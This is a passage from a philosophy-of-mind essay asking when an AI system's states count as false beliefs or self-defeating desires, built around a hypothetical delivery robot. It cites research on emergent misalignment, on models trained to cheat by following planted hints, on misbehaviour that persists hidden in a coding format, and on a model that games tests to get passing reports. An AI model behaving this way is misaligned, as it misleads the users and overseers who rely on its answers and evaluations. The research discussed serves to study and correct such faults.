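Here e is the remaining error in the weights, each v_k is a direction in which they could move, and λ_k is how steeply the loss curves in that direction. If λ is 100 for grammatical features and 1 for features of meaning, the same remaining error produces a push 100 times larger on grammar. But the grammatical term shrinks as the model learns grammar, so on this account the model should learn meaning too if training lasts long enough.

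Something similar happens in reinforcement learning. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) found that easy problems produced larger gradients than hard ones in language models whose answers a program could check. Training a small Llama model only on hard problems was much slower, but given 128 attempts, the resulting model did better on problems the original model couldn't solve.

Gradient starvation explains K's survival well if the training buildings have little or no glass, but poorly if glass is common, because K gives the wrong answer around glass. If K makes the robot 99 per cent confident that the way is clear when it isn't, the correction from that example is close to the largest possible. If the robot still has K after thousands of crashes, the camera is the first thing to suspect.

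### Avoiding the evidence

K leads the robot into situations that would correct K if the robot were still learning, whereas a false belief that something is *bad* keeps a system that has it away from the situations that would correct it.

Suppose that a robot gains 1 point by taking a lift on four trips out of five and loses 3 points on the other, when the doors jam. On average, it gains 0.2 points per trip. A hundred robots try the lift, and each stops using it if its own average falls below zero. The doors jam on the first trip for about 20 robots, which then stop using the lift. About 16 more get a jam on their second trip, which brings their average to −1, so they stop too. After two trips, about 36 robots have wrongly concluded that the lift isn't worth using, and they will never discover the mistake because they no longer ride it. A robot that has been lucky so far may overrate the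 lift, but it keeps riding and soon corrects its estimate.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the *hot stove effect*. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, extended the theory to learners that still use an option that seems worse, but less often. Attention can have a similar effect, since a robot that has stopped attending to reflections won't notice that they come before crashes.

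This work is mostly about people and organisations, or about learning in the abstract, so it doesn't show how many errors in trained AI systems persist for this reason. But the remedy is fairly clear: the makers could send every robot up in the lift one day a month, whatever it had concluded. That wouldn't help with D, because D already produces plenty of evidence against itself at distant docks.

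### Shared parts

The robot may use the same early image processing for K as for finding doors and reading signs. A change that stopped K from coming on in front of glass could then make the robot worse at these other tasks, and training that scored all of them together might undo the change.

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, measured both the benefit and the cost of several corrections. They trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint towards a wrong answer, and then tried to remove the habit. The cheating rate below is the share of questions that a model got right without a hint and changed to the planted answer with one. The results are for Qwen3-4B, the smaller of two models:

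| Correction | Cheating rate | Accuracy without hints |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 46.8% |
| Supervised training on correct answers | 3.9% | 47.4% |
| Short supervised training, then GRPO | 1.3% | 40.8% |
| GRPO alone | 74.8% | 25.1% |
| PEARL | 1.6% | 49.7% |

PEARL, the researchers' own method, is a form of GRPO in which the model also practises recovering from the middle of a cheating answer. It removed nearly as much cheating as short supervised training followed by GRPO, but without any loss of accuracy, so the loss came from the correction method and was avoidable. Every method made the larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, more accurate than it had been when it was cheating.

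Results for training on hard examples conflict. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that hard examples occasionally help but more often destabilise or degrade what the model could already do. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* reports more encouraging results, though the two papers measured different things.

Research on emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training, gives more direct evidence of shared parts. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a feature in GPT-4o's activations that responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the model misbehave, and weakening it in misaligned models made them behave better. A model presumably needs something like this feature to predict a villain's next line, so deleting it might make the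 model worse at fiction. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked the attention heads, which carry information between words, in separately fine-tuned models by how much they contributed to misalignment. Three of the top five head locations were the same in every model. The models may therefore be reusing parts they already had, though the overlap doesn't show that those parts do anything useful.

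### Behaviour that stops while the state remains

Retraining might teach the robot to brake whenever K comes on in a building with a lot of glass. The crashes would stop, but K would still come on and still be false. Several experiments have tested for this pattern. They use the same training methods, but they test abilities and habits and don't directly test false beliefs.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, trained small models to count how often a letter occurs in a string. They then fine-tuned the models to count b's, often using strings with exactly one more b than a, which a model could get right by counting the a's and adding one. Models with little earlier practice at counting b's seem to have done this, since they did well only on strings with that pattern. These models also appeared to have lost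 the ability to report the number of a's, but when the fine-tuning had used small steps, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored it. The researchers call the small set of changes that hid the ability a *wrapper*.

They found something similar in models that wrote children's stories. They fine-tuned these models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. For comparison, they also trained a model to write twists when it had never seen stories with them. At the start of this training, the comparison model and two of the fine-tuned ones each wrote apparent twists in 12 per cent of their stories. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned models had reached 56 and 44 per cent, and the comparison model 31 per cent. After 300 steps, the figures were 69, 81 and 44 per cent.

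A newer experiment explains why the inner state lasts longer than the behaviour. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on an artificial language. In the main version, each symbol had six interchangeable expansions, and they then fine-tuned the models on text that used only three of them. The share of the three deleted expansions in the models' writing fell from a half to almost nothing. Inside the models, however, deleted and permitted expansions of the same symbol continued to produce nearly identical activations for orders of magnitude more training steps. During that time, the models could still use deleted expansions in their input to predict what came next.

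Luo and colleagues argue that the gradient pushes steadily against *writing* the deleted expansions but on average has no effect on the states that represent them, which wear away only through the random part of each update. With the optimiser they used, a steady push moves a weight by about ηt after t steps of size η, whereas random nudges move it by about η√t. The time needed to move a weight a given distance should therefore be proportional to 1/η for a steady push and 1/η² for random nudges. If η is ten times smaller, the behaviour should take ten times as long to disappear and the inner state a hundred times as long. The results at three step sizes fit this prediction well.

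They also trained a model on English and French and then on English alone. The model stopped writing French long before the hundredth step, but its internal states for French started to deteriorate only after about that point. Until then, it recovered French immediately when they put French back into the training, but afterwards it relearned the language much less easily. In larger models that write code, they found a similar separation between output and internal states only in limited cases.

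Tests of behaviour can miss a fault that remains in one domain. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it misbehave widely. After further fine-tuning on 10,000 harmless chat examples, it gave almost no bad answers to the standard test questions. When a prompt asked for answers in a format that resembled the code, it gave bad answers about ten times as often, though still only 0.41 per cent of the time. The difference was much larger when the researchers mixed the two kinds of data from the start. A model trained on a mix containing 90 per cent insecure code gave bad answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions, but to 25 per cent of the same questions in the coding format.

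Relapse after correction is weaker evidence than it seems that the faulty state survived. He et al. used supervised training to cut GPT-OSS-20B's cheating rate from 70.3 to 5.9 per cent. Training on another 2,000 examples of cheating then raised it to 35.5 per cent, or to 21.8 per cent when the model had been corrected with PEARL instead. But the first 2,000 examples had raised the original model's rate from 26.1 to 70.3 per cent, so the corrected models seem to have ended up cheating less than a model learning to cheat for the first time. The two rounds of training may have differed in other ways, but we would not expect this result if correction had hidden the old habit and left it intact. After supervised correction, training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning problems also raised the cheating rate, to 11.1 per cent, which could be a partial return to the original model's tendency to rely on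 hints.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found, by contrast, that models adapted faster to the kind of data they had been trained on before, and the longer that earlier training lasted, the faster they adapted. After benign training had corrected emergent misalignment, a few steps of renewed harmful training brought it back.

Acting directly on the inner state doesn't always work either. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalised the internal features most responsible for emergent misalignment, but the misbehaviour gradually returned under prolonged training, apparently by other internal routes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) instead removed the relevant directions from the activations, and the misbehaviour did not return during a second pass through the data.

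### Errors that retraining removed

Some faults disappear quickly. Placing the coin randomly in only 2 per cent of levels changed the CoinRun agents a great deal. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, about 120 examples of correct code reduced GPT-4o's misalignment score to 0.1 per cent, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested 12 kinds of corrective data on each of 12 kinds of misaligned model. Misalignment was low after training in most of these combinations, even when the corrective data had little to do with the original fault.

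These results don't contradict Dubiński and colleagues, whose model also appeared well behaved on standard questions. But even with the coding format, their model misbehaved very rarely after 10,000 harmless examples, so the training probably did more than hide the problem. The paper on persona features found that some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps, and it cautions against assuming that light retraining would remove other faults. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts more doubt on the whole phenomenon. Correction looked almost immediate at first, but after the researchers evened out an incidental difference in the data, models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The paper found no stable internal sign of either condition.

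K may therefore soon disappear if the new training includes plenty of glass that the camera can detect, but it will probably survive if the training is brief and mainly teaches the robot when to brake.

### What K means after retraining

So far we have assumed that a surviving K still means that the way is clear. But if K's content depends on selection, further training might change it.

In the 1990s, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Paul Griffiths proposed the *modern history* account of function. Schwartz's *Proper Function and Recent Selection* describes it as the view that a trait has a function only if selection has recently favoured its owners because the trait performed that function.

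Suppose the company retrains the robot in buildings where every unbroken image comes from a closed glass door, and the doors open when the robot touches them. Driving forward works every time, so training doesn't have to change the weights that produce K. On the first day, K is false in front of a door, because the way isn't clear. The robot gets through by luck, like Papineau's thirsty monkey that happened on a pool. After a year of this training, the same door still produces the same image and the same K. But on the modern-history account, the robot now has K because K got it through doors, and no longer because of what K did in the old corridors. K now means roughly that the robot can get through, which is true.

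K has stopped being false although nothing inside the robot has changed. If the *original* selection fixes content, K still means that the way is clear and is still false. A belief could become true just because time has passed, as a man can become an uncle without any change in himself, because on any etiological view content depends partly on things outside the system.

Schwartz raises a more serious problem. A trait may persist because no alternatives have arisen, or because selection favoured it for some other effect. In either case, recent selection has not favoured the trait for doing its job, so on the modern-history account that job is not its function. If K works at every door, training may have no error to correct, and so there may be no selection. K would then mean nothing and be neither true nor false. The same would follow if K had survived only because it shared weights with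 the robot's ability to read signs. Schwartz proposes instead that a trait can keep its function by continuing to be useful, as K is at the doors.

The modern-history account may provide an answer, at least for networks still in training. Luo and colleagues found that random nudges during training slowly wear away states that neither help nor hurt performance. If K stays intact for long enough under the same nudges, that is probably because the robot does worse whenever K weakens, and the next updates restore it. This looks like recent selection for getting through doors. Updates stopped restoring the bilingual model's states for French once the French text stopped, so on a strict modern-history account those states would lose their functions while still intact.

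It is harder to say how recent the selection has to be. It seems better to count training steps than years, because K then keeps the content it had when training ended for as long as the robot's weights stay fixed. If we counted years, K would lose its meaning once the robot had been in storage long enough, which is absurd. During retraining, there may be a long period when there is no fact about whether K means that the way is clear or that the robot can get through.

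If the glass doesn't open, retraining has to change what the robot does. It might disconnect K from the motors and connect it to the brakes. The same images would still activate K, but the robot would now stop. After enough of this, the robot would have K because stopping had saved it from collisions, so K would mean that there is glass ahead. If only the original selection counted, we would have to say that the robot stops because it believes the way is clear, which is a poor explanation.

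The engineers would find no errors as long as they tested the robot in glass buildings. But if they sent it back to its old office, where K used to be true, K would now come on falsely in every clear corridor and the robot would stand still.

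## Do other theories of mind explain these errors better?

On the etiological view, K is false in front of glass because of what happened in training. But someone who knew nothing about the training could watch the robot hit a glass wall and still conclude that it thought the way was clear. On several other theories, beliefs and desires depend on what a system does, what it would do, or what people use it for, not on its past. For each theory, we can ask whether K and D are in error, whose standard the error breaks, and what evidence would reveal it.

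### Making sense of the robot's behaviour

*Interpretationism* is the view that a system's beliefs and desires are the ones that the best interpretation assigns to it. In the 1970s, Donald Davidson and David Lewis asked how we could work out from scratch what a person believes, wants and means. Davidson imagined an interpreter who knows only how the person behaves, while Lewis's interpreter knows every physical fact about the person (Chalmers, 2025, *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*). Daniel Dennett later proposed treating a system as having whatever beliefs and desires best predict its behaviour.

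A good interpretation makes the system's beliefs mostly true and its actions mostly sensible, and these aims conflict for K. In the earlier example, "the way is clear" is true in 88.2 per cent of the episodes in which K is on. "Nothing visible is in the way" is true in all of them, so an interpreter who cared most about truth would choose that content, and the error would disappear. But the interpreter would then have to add the belief that it is safe to drive wherever nothing visible is in the way, which is false when the obstacle is glass.

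An interpreter can easily treat a single crash as a mistake. If the robot hits every glass wall it meets, the interpreter may want to change the content of the belief, or deny that the robot has beliefs at all. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deflating Deflationism* that failure on one kind of task doesn't always justify this. Language models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry", but they receive words as fragments rather than letters, so the failure is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. Similarly, the robot's camera can't detect clean glass, which explains the crashes without changing what K means.

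D is harder to interpret. If the robot wants to be at the dock, every trip succeeds, but this desire doesn't explain why it goes only when its charge is 50 or less. The interpreter could say instead that the robot wants charge and falsely believes that every trip adds some. This would explain the behaviour, but nothing in the robot corresponds to the false belief. Davidson's interpreter couldn't know this, whereas Lewis's could look inside and find that the robot never estimates how much charge a trip will use.

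Chalmers extends Lewis's project to neural networks and lists a network's history among the facts an interpreter may use. An interpretationist could therefore consult the training records before deciding whether the robot's state is about charge or docking. If the records are only evidence, an interpretation that fits the robot's present behaviour better could still override them. But if the correct interpretation must fit the history, interpretationism becomes a version of the etiological view.

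### Does an agent have to be coherent?

Interpretationism has difficulty with systems that regularly defeat their own aims, because it identifies those aims from a coherent pattern of behaviour. Shea (2026), in *Representation and Agency*, contrasts *instrumentalist* accounts of this kind, which require some coherence, with *realist* ones, on which goals are real internal states that the system uses in its calculations. On a realist account, each state can have its content independently of the others, so a system could have many goals that constantly interfered with one another.

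Shea gives the example of someone at a buffet who wants both food and his friends' good opinion. If he favours one goal now and the other a minute later, he may achieve neither. Shea argues that being an agent is partly a matter of having ways to trade off goals consistently. Systems need these more as their ways of choosing actions become more complex, and Shea thinks engineers who want to build AI agents will have to provide them through design or training. *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (Shea 2025), the paper his post summarises, adds that biologists make a similar assumption when they treat an evolved organism as a rational agent. Shea doesn't take sides between realism and instrumentalism.

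D isn't quite the kind of case Shea describes, because the robot would frustrate its desire for charge even if it wanted nothing else. But a similar remedy would work if the robot compared its charge before and after each trip and stopped visiting any dock that left it with less. On a realist account, a robot without this check still wants charge but is less of an agent. On an instrumentalist account, its trips to distant docks are evidence that it doesn't want charge. The realist description seems better here because it explains why comparing the charge would be the right check to add.

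A commenter on Shea's post points out that realists need to explain how states with separate contents come to cohere. Training may be part of the explanation, because a robot whose goals constantly clashed would earn little reward. But a clash can persist through training if it happens in only a small share of buildings, so we should expect coherence to fail in some domains.

### Belief as a pattern

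In *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is someone disposed to act, think and feel as extraverts do, whatever happens in the brain to produce this. On his view, believing something is likewise having the right pattern of dispositions, however they arose. He calls this *superficialism* and counts Davidson's and Dennett's views as versions of it, although his own includes conscious experience as well as behaviour.

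Schwitzgebel suggests the term "belief*" for a state that has everything a belief needs except consciousness, since we may never agree on whether robots are conscious. Chalmers similarly writes of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*.

Suppose someone moves the pills while a nursing robot is out of the room. When the robot returns to the old drawer, Schwitzgebel thinks we would naturally say that it believes the pills are there. The delivery robot in front of glass also acts like someone with a false belief. But when the nursing robot finds the drawer empty, it asks whether somebody has moved the pills, or starts searching. The delivery robot drives into the same wall again the next time it encounters it. Schwitzgebel expects a belief* to be stable *unless* there is new evidence against it, so K is at best an in-between case.

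That may be a fair description of such a simple robot. Superficialism also gives the more natural answer about the robot with randomly generated weights, which is that it would have the same beliefs* as its trained twin from the start. Landau and Keren note that, on Shea's theory, a newly formed Swampman's states have no settled content. But superficialism doesn't settle whether K is about the corridor or only about what is visible, because the robot's dispositions fit both. Schwitzgebel might not mind, since he asks only that a description be good enough for the purpose at hand.

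His paper is about belief, but we could treat desire the same way. The robot heads for the dock when its battery is low, as something that wants charge typically would, but it lacks other typical behaviors, such as looking for another socket or giving up on a dock that drains it. D would then be another in-between case, with no clear answer about whether it defeats itself.

### Success without history

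*Success semantics*, which J. T. Whyte developed in the early 1990s, defines a belief by what would make actions based on it succeed. *Artificial Moral Patients* (Nye and Yoldas, 2021) summarises the theory in three principles, two of which define representations and goals. A state represents that P if it combines with the system's goals to cause behaviour that would achieve those goals if P were true. A state is a goal for O if it combines with the system's representations to cause behaviour that would bring about O if those representations were accurate.

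These two principles define goals and representations in terms of each other, so the remaining principle fixes the content of some *basic* goals independently. O is the object of a basic goal if getting O makes the goal go away and strengthens the tendency to do whatever led to O. A hard blow to the stomach may end someone's craving for cherries, but it isn't the object of the craving because it won't teach her to seek out more blows.

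Papineau's account of belief starts from a similar idea but adds a history of selection. Even without that history, the idea implies that K means the way is clear, because driving forward gets the robot to its desk or its dock if the way is clear. K is therefore false in front of glass, by a standard that depends on the robot's own goals. An engineer could check this by sending the robot to many destinations and seeing what has to be true for it to arrive.

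The principle about basic goals also seems to give the right answer about D, but it runs into trouble once training ends. A charge above 50 keeps D switched off, and in training such a charge strengthened the tendency to go to the dock. D comes back on after a trip to a distant dock, so its goal is unfulfilled. But the robot's weights no longer change, so nothing it does now can strengthen any tendency. Taken literally, the principle implies that the robot lost all its basic goals when training ended. We could avoid this by counting what strengthened D in the past, but then D's content depends on history after all. Or we could count what would strengthen D if training resumed, but that depends on what the engineers would choose to reward.

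Nye and Yoldas use success semantics to argue that the AI systems of 2021 almost certainly had no minds, so we could not wrong them by harming them. They think a state has a definite content only if it can combine with a wide variety of other representations and goals. A person's idea of moving a piece is useful in many situations outside chess, but a chess program's states are useful only in chess. We describe those states as being about pieces and winning because we built the program to win at chess. By this reasoning, K may be about corridors only because the robot's makers care about corridors, and the crash would be an error only by their standard.

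They don't say how much variety is enough, and K does work with any destination in the building. Their premise that AI systems perform a narrow range of tasks is also out of date. The language model that Slocum and colleagues trained to believe a false baking temperature used that temperature in oven software and bakery budgets as well as in recipes. If flexibility gives a state its content, the argument now supports attributing beliefs to some AI systems.

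### Functions without history

Nanay keeps functions but bases them on what could happen instead of on history. On his account, a state represents something if carrying information about it *would* help the organism in circumstances fairly similar to the actual ones. If K had carried information about whether the way was clear, it would have stayed off in front of the glass, and the robot wouldn't have crashed. So K has the function of indicating a clear way and fails to perform it. This would be true even if the robot's weights were random.

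Nanay measures benefit by an organism's fitness, but robots don't reproduce, so we would need a substitute, such as the number of deliveries. We would also need to limit which possibilities count. The robot would do better if K carried information about wet floors or jammed lifts, but K doesn't seem to be about these. Nanay faces a similar problem with ears. If wiggling your ears killed every approaching predator, it would help you survive, but he denies that ears are for this because the possibility is too remote. He says that which possibilities are close enough depends on what we are trying to explain.

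This makes K's content depend partly on the interests of whoever is explaining the crash. The etiological view has an advantage here because K never indicated wet floors in training, so indicating them can't be why the robot has K.

Nanay's theory explains less about D. He discusses someone who catches a hand grenade and dies. The person's sense of where the grenade was, which guided the catch, was accurate, and the same information could have helped him duck. Nanay says the trouble lies in the beliefs and desires connected to it. Similarly, the robot may represent a distant dock's position perfectly and still lose charge by going there. The fault is in D, but Nanay excludes desires from his theory, so it can't explain what D is for.

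### What people use the system for

A 2026 conference abstract, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, most directly challenges the etiological view of AI. It argues that functions in AI systems come from people's purposes and not from training. A system has a *deployment function* to do X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. A part of the system has the function of doing F if, by doing F, it helps the system do X.

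A part can have such a function even if no one knows about the part, as the minerals that made Roman concrete durable did. K's function is to indicate that the way is clear, because doing so helps the robot deliver parcels, even if the robot's makers have never heard of K.

The abstract lists three requirements for a theory of this kind. The theory must allow parts to malfunction, whereas on Cummins's account they would merely play a different causal role. It must allow states to misrepresent. And the functions it describes must be relevant to what researchers want to explain. Etiological functions also meet the first two requirements, but according to the abstract they are less relevant to researchers, who usually want to predict failures and make systems serve us better. For those purposes, researchers need to know how the parts contribute to the tasks people use the system for now, which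 may not be what training rewarded.

Researchers sometimes infer a part's function from the function of the whole system. *Use and usability* (2026) describes a hypothesis that the middle layers of image classifiers have the sub-goal of separating different features of the image, as a step towards classifying it. The paper calls this way of dividing up a network convenient and sometimes justifiable. But this example doesn't favour deployment functions in particular, because training also rewarded classifying images.

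The theory gives sensible answers about both K and D. K is false in front of glass because it isn't helping the robot to deliver, and D is failing at the distant dock because it isn't doing its job of keeping the robot charged for work. To find these errors, an engineer would need to know what the robot is for and how its parts contribute to that purpose, but wouldn't need training records.

In some cases the theory does better than the etiological view. If engineers average two separately trained networks and get a new state that happens to help the robot steer, the state has a deployment function as soon as people put the robot to work, without further selection.

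The theories also disagree about the pre-trained language model that still answers "Warsaw" after Poland has moved its capital. The answer is a success by the standard of the model's training, but if a company uses the model to answer factual questions, the model fails to perform its deployment function. A defender of the etiological view can agree that the model is failing its users and add that it is doing what its training selected it to do, which helps explain why it gives the wrong answer.

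### When the standard belongs to the users

Suppose a company that fits glass doors buys one of the delivery robots to find doors that need a warning sticker. Its staff let the robot drive around, and they put a sticker on every door it hits. K helps by coming on whenever nothing visible is in the way. When K comes on in front of clean glass, it is now performing its deployment function perfectly.

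If the robot delivers parcels in the morning and finds doors in the afternoon, K would be false in the morning and true in the afternoon, even with the same weights and in front of the same door. Since the designers' purposes also count, K might even be false for deliveries and true for door inspections at the same moment. A defender could reply that this is harmless, because people use one tool for several jobs. But the door company's method works because the robot takes the way to be clear when it isn't. The etiological view can account for this directly, because it counts K as false all day and allows that its being false is useful to people in the afternoon.

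Under deployment functions, a system can produce a result that users dislike without misrepresenting anything. If the robot enters a private room because it correctly represents the door as unlocked, that state has carried the information it was supposed to carry. So the theory can distinguish a false belief from a true belief that leads to an unwelcome result, but its standard of error still depends on what people want from the system.

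Another difficulty is that a part has a deployment function only if it contributes something. Suppose the company moves all its robots to an office where every unbroken image comes from a glass wall. K never helps with a delivery there, so by the abstract's definition it seems to have no function and can't be false. According to the abstract, a part malfunctions when it fails to make its "characteristic contribution". A defender could reply that K's characteristic contribution is the one it made in other buildings, but this relies on the past, since no robot is making that contribution now. The defender could instead count what K *would* contribute in an ordinary office, but would have to explain, like Nanay, which possibilities matter.

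A system whose goals differ from its users' goals is even harder for the theory to describe. On the etiological view, the programming model that cheated during training arguably wants a report that its code passed the tests. Nobody designed or uses the model to produce false reports, so this desire doesn't correspond to any deployment function. The theory can describe the model as failing to write working code, but not as succeeding at something else.

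This weakens the abstract's claim that deployment functions are more relevant to researchers' aims. An engineer who wants to predict when the model will cheat needs to know what it is pursuing, and she can't learn that from what its users hoped for. The theory could still cover some of the model's *beliefs*, since a state that tracks whether the tests will run is useful in honest programming too. A safety laboratory might also use the model to study cheating, which would give the relevant states a deployment function, but the model surely had its goal before the study began.

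The etiological view doesn't always do better with misaligned goals. The CoinRun agents' training left it unclear whether they wanted the coin, the wall or just to go right. Their deployment function was clearly to get the coin, but we can't infer from that what they wanted.

Another alternative to training, besides the users' purposes, is the system's own ways of correcting itself. The online essay *autonomy as taking responsibility for reference maintenance* suggests that these can determine what counts as an error, even if nobody intended them to. If the robot tapped the space ahead with a bumper and switched K off whenever the bumper hit something, that would suggest K was about a clear way, not a clear picture. The robot in the example has no such mechanism, so this idea can't settle what its K means, but it might help with more sophisticated systems.

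### Which conditions count

The theories agree about K more often than about D:

| Theory | K in front of glass | D at a distant dock | Whose standard | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etiological view | False | Works against a desire for charge | The system's, from its history | Training records, retraining |
| Interpretationism | Probably false | A false belief or a desire to dock | The system's, as best interpreted | Behaviour, and for Lewis the inner workings |
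| Superficialism | An in-between case of false belief | No clear answer | The system's, from its dispositions | Behaviour in varied situations |
| Success semantics | False, if the robot is flexible enough | Unfulfilled, if past learning counts | The system's goals | What makes its actions succeed |
| Nanay's theory | False | Not covered | What would help the system | Tests of what would happen if K worked |
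| Deployment functions | False when the robot is delivering | Fails to keep the robot working | People's purposes | Current use and how the parts contribute |

The etiological view's best reply to its rivals is that they all need some way to choose which conditions count. K occurs when the way is clear in ordinary corridors, but also when glass blocks the way. To call the glass cases errors, we need a reason to give the corridors more weight. An interpreter can appeal to what makes the best sense overall, Nanay to possibilities that are close enough, and a user to the job at hand. On the etiological view, the conditions that count are those of the corridors in which training strengthened K, which are the same no matter who is asking.

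Some philosophers doubt that any theory can avoid depending on the explainer's interests. Egan, in *Content is pragmatic*, argues that even Shea's theory needs pragmatic considerations to arrive at definite contents. She accepts this because she thinks scientific explanations don't strictly need content. If she is right, calling K false may be a useful way to describe the crash rather than a further fact about the robot. The history would still explain why the robot has a state that leads it into glass.

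The rival theories have a practical advantage because their evidence is easier to get. As Grzankowski and colleagues point out, the companies that build language models usually own the training data, and outsiders can't inspect it. The robot's makers can rerun its training without glass or with unpowered docks and see whether K and D still develop. Anyone else has to infer what the training selected for by watching how the robot behaves, which is the same evidence Davidson's interpreter would use.
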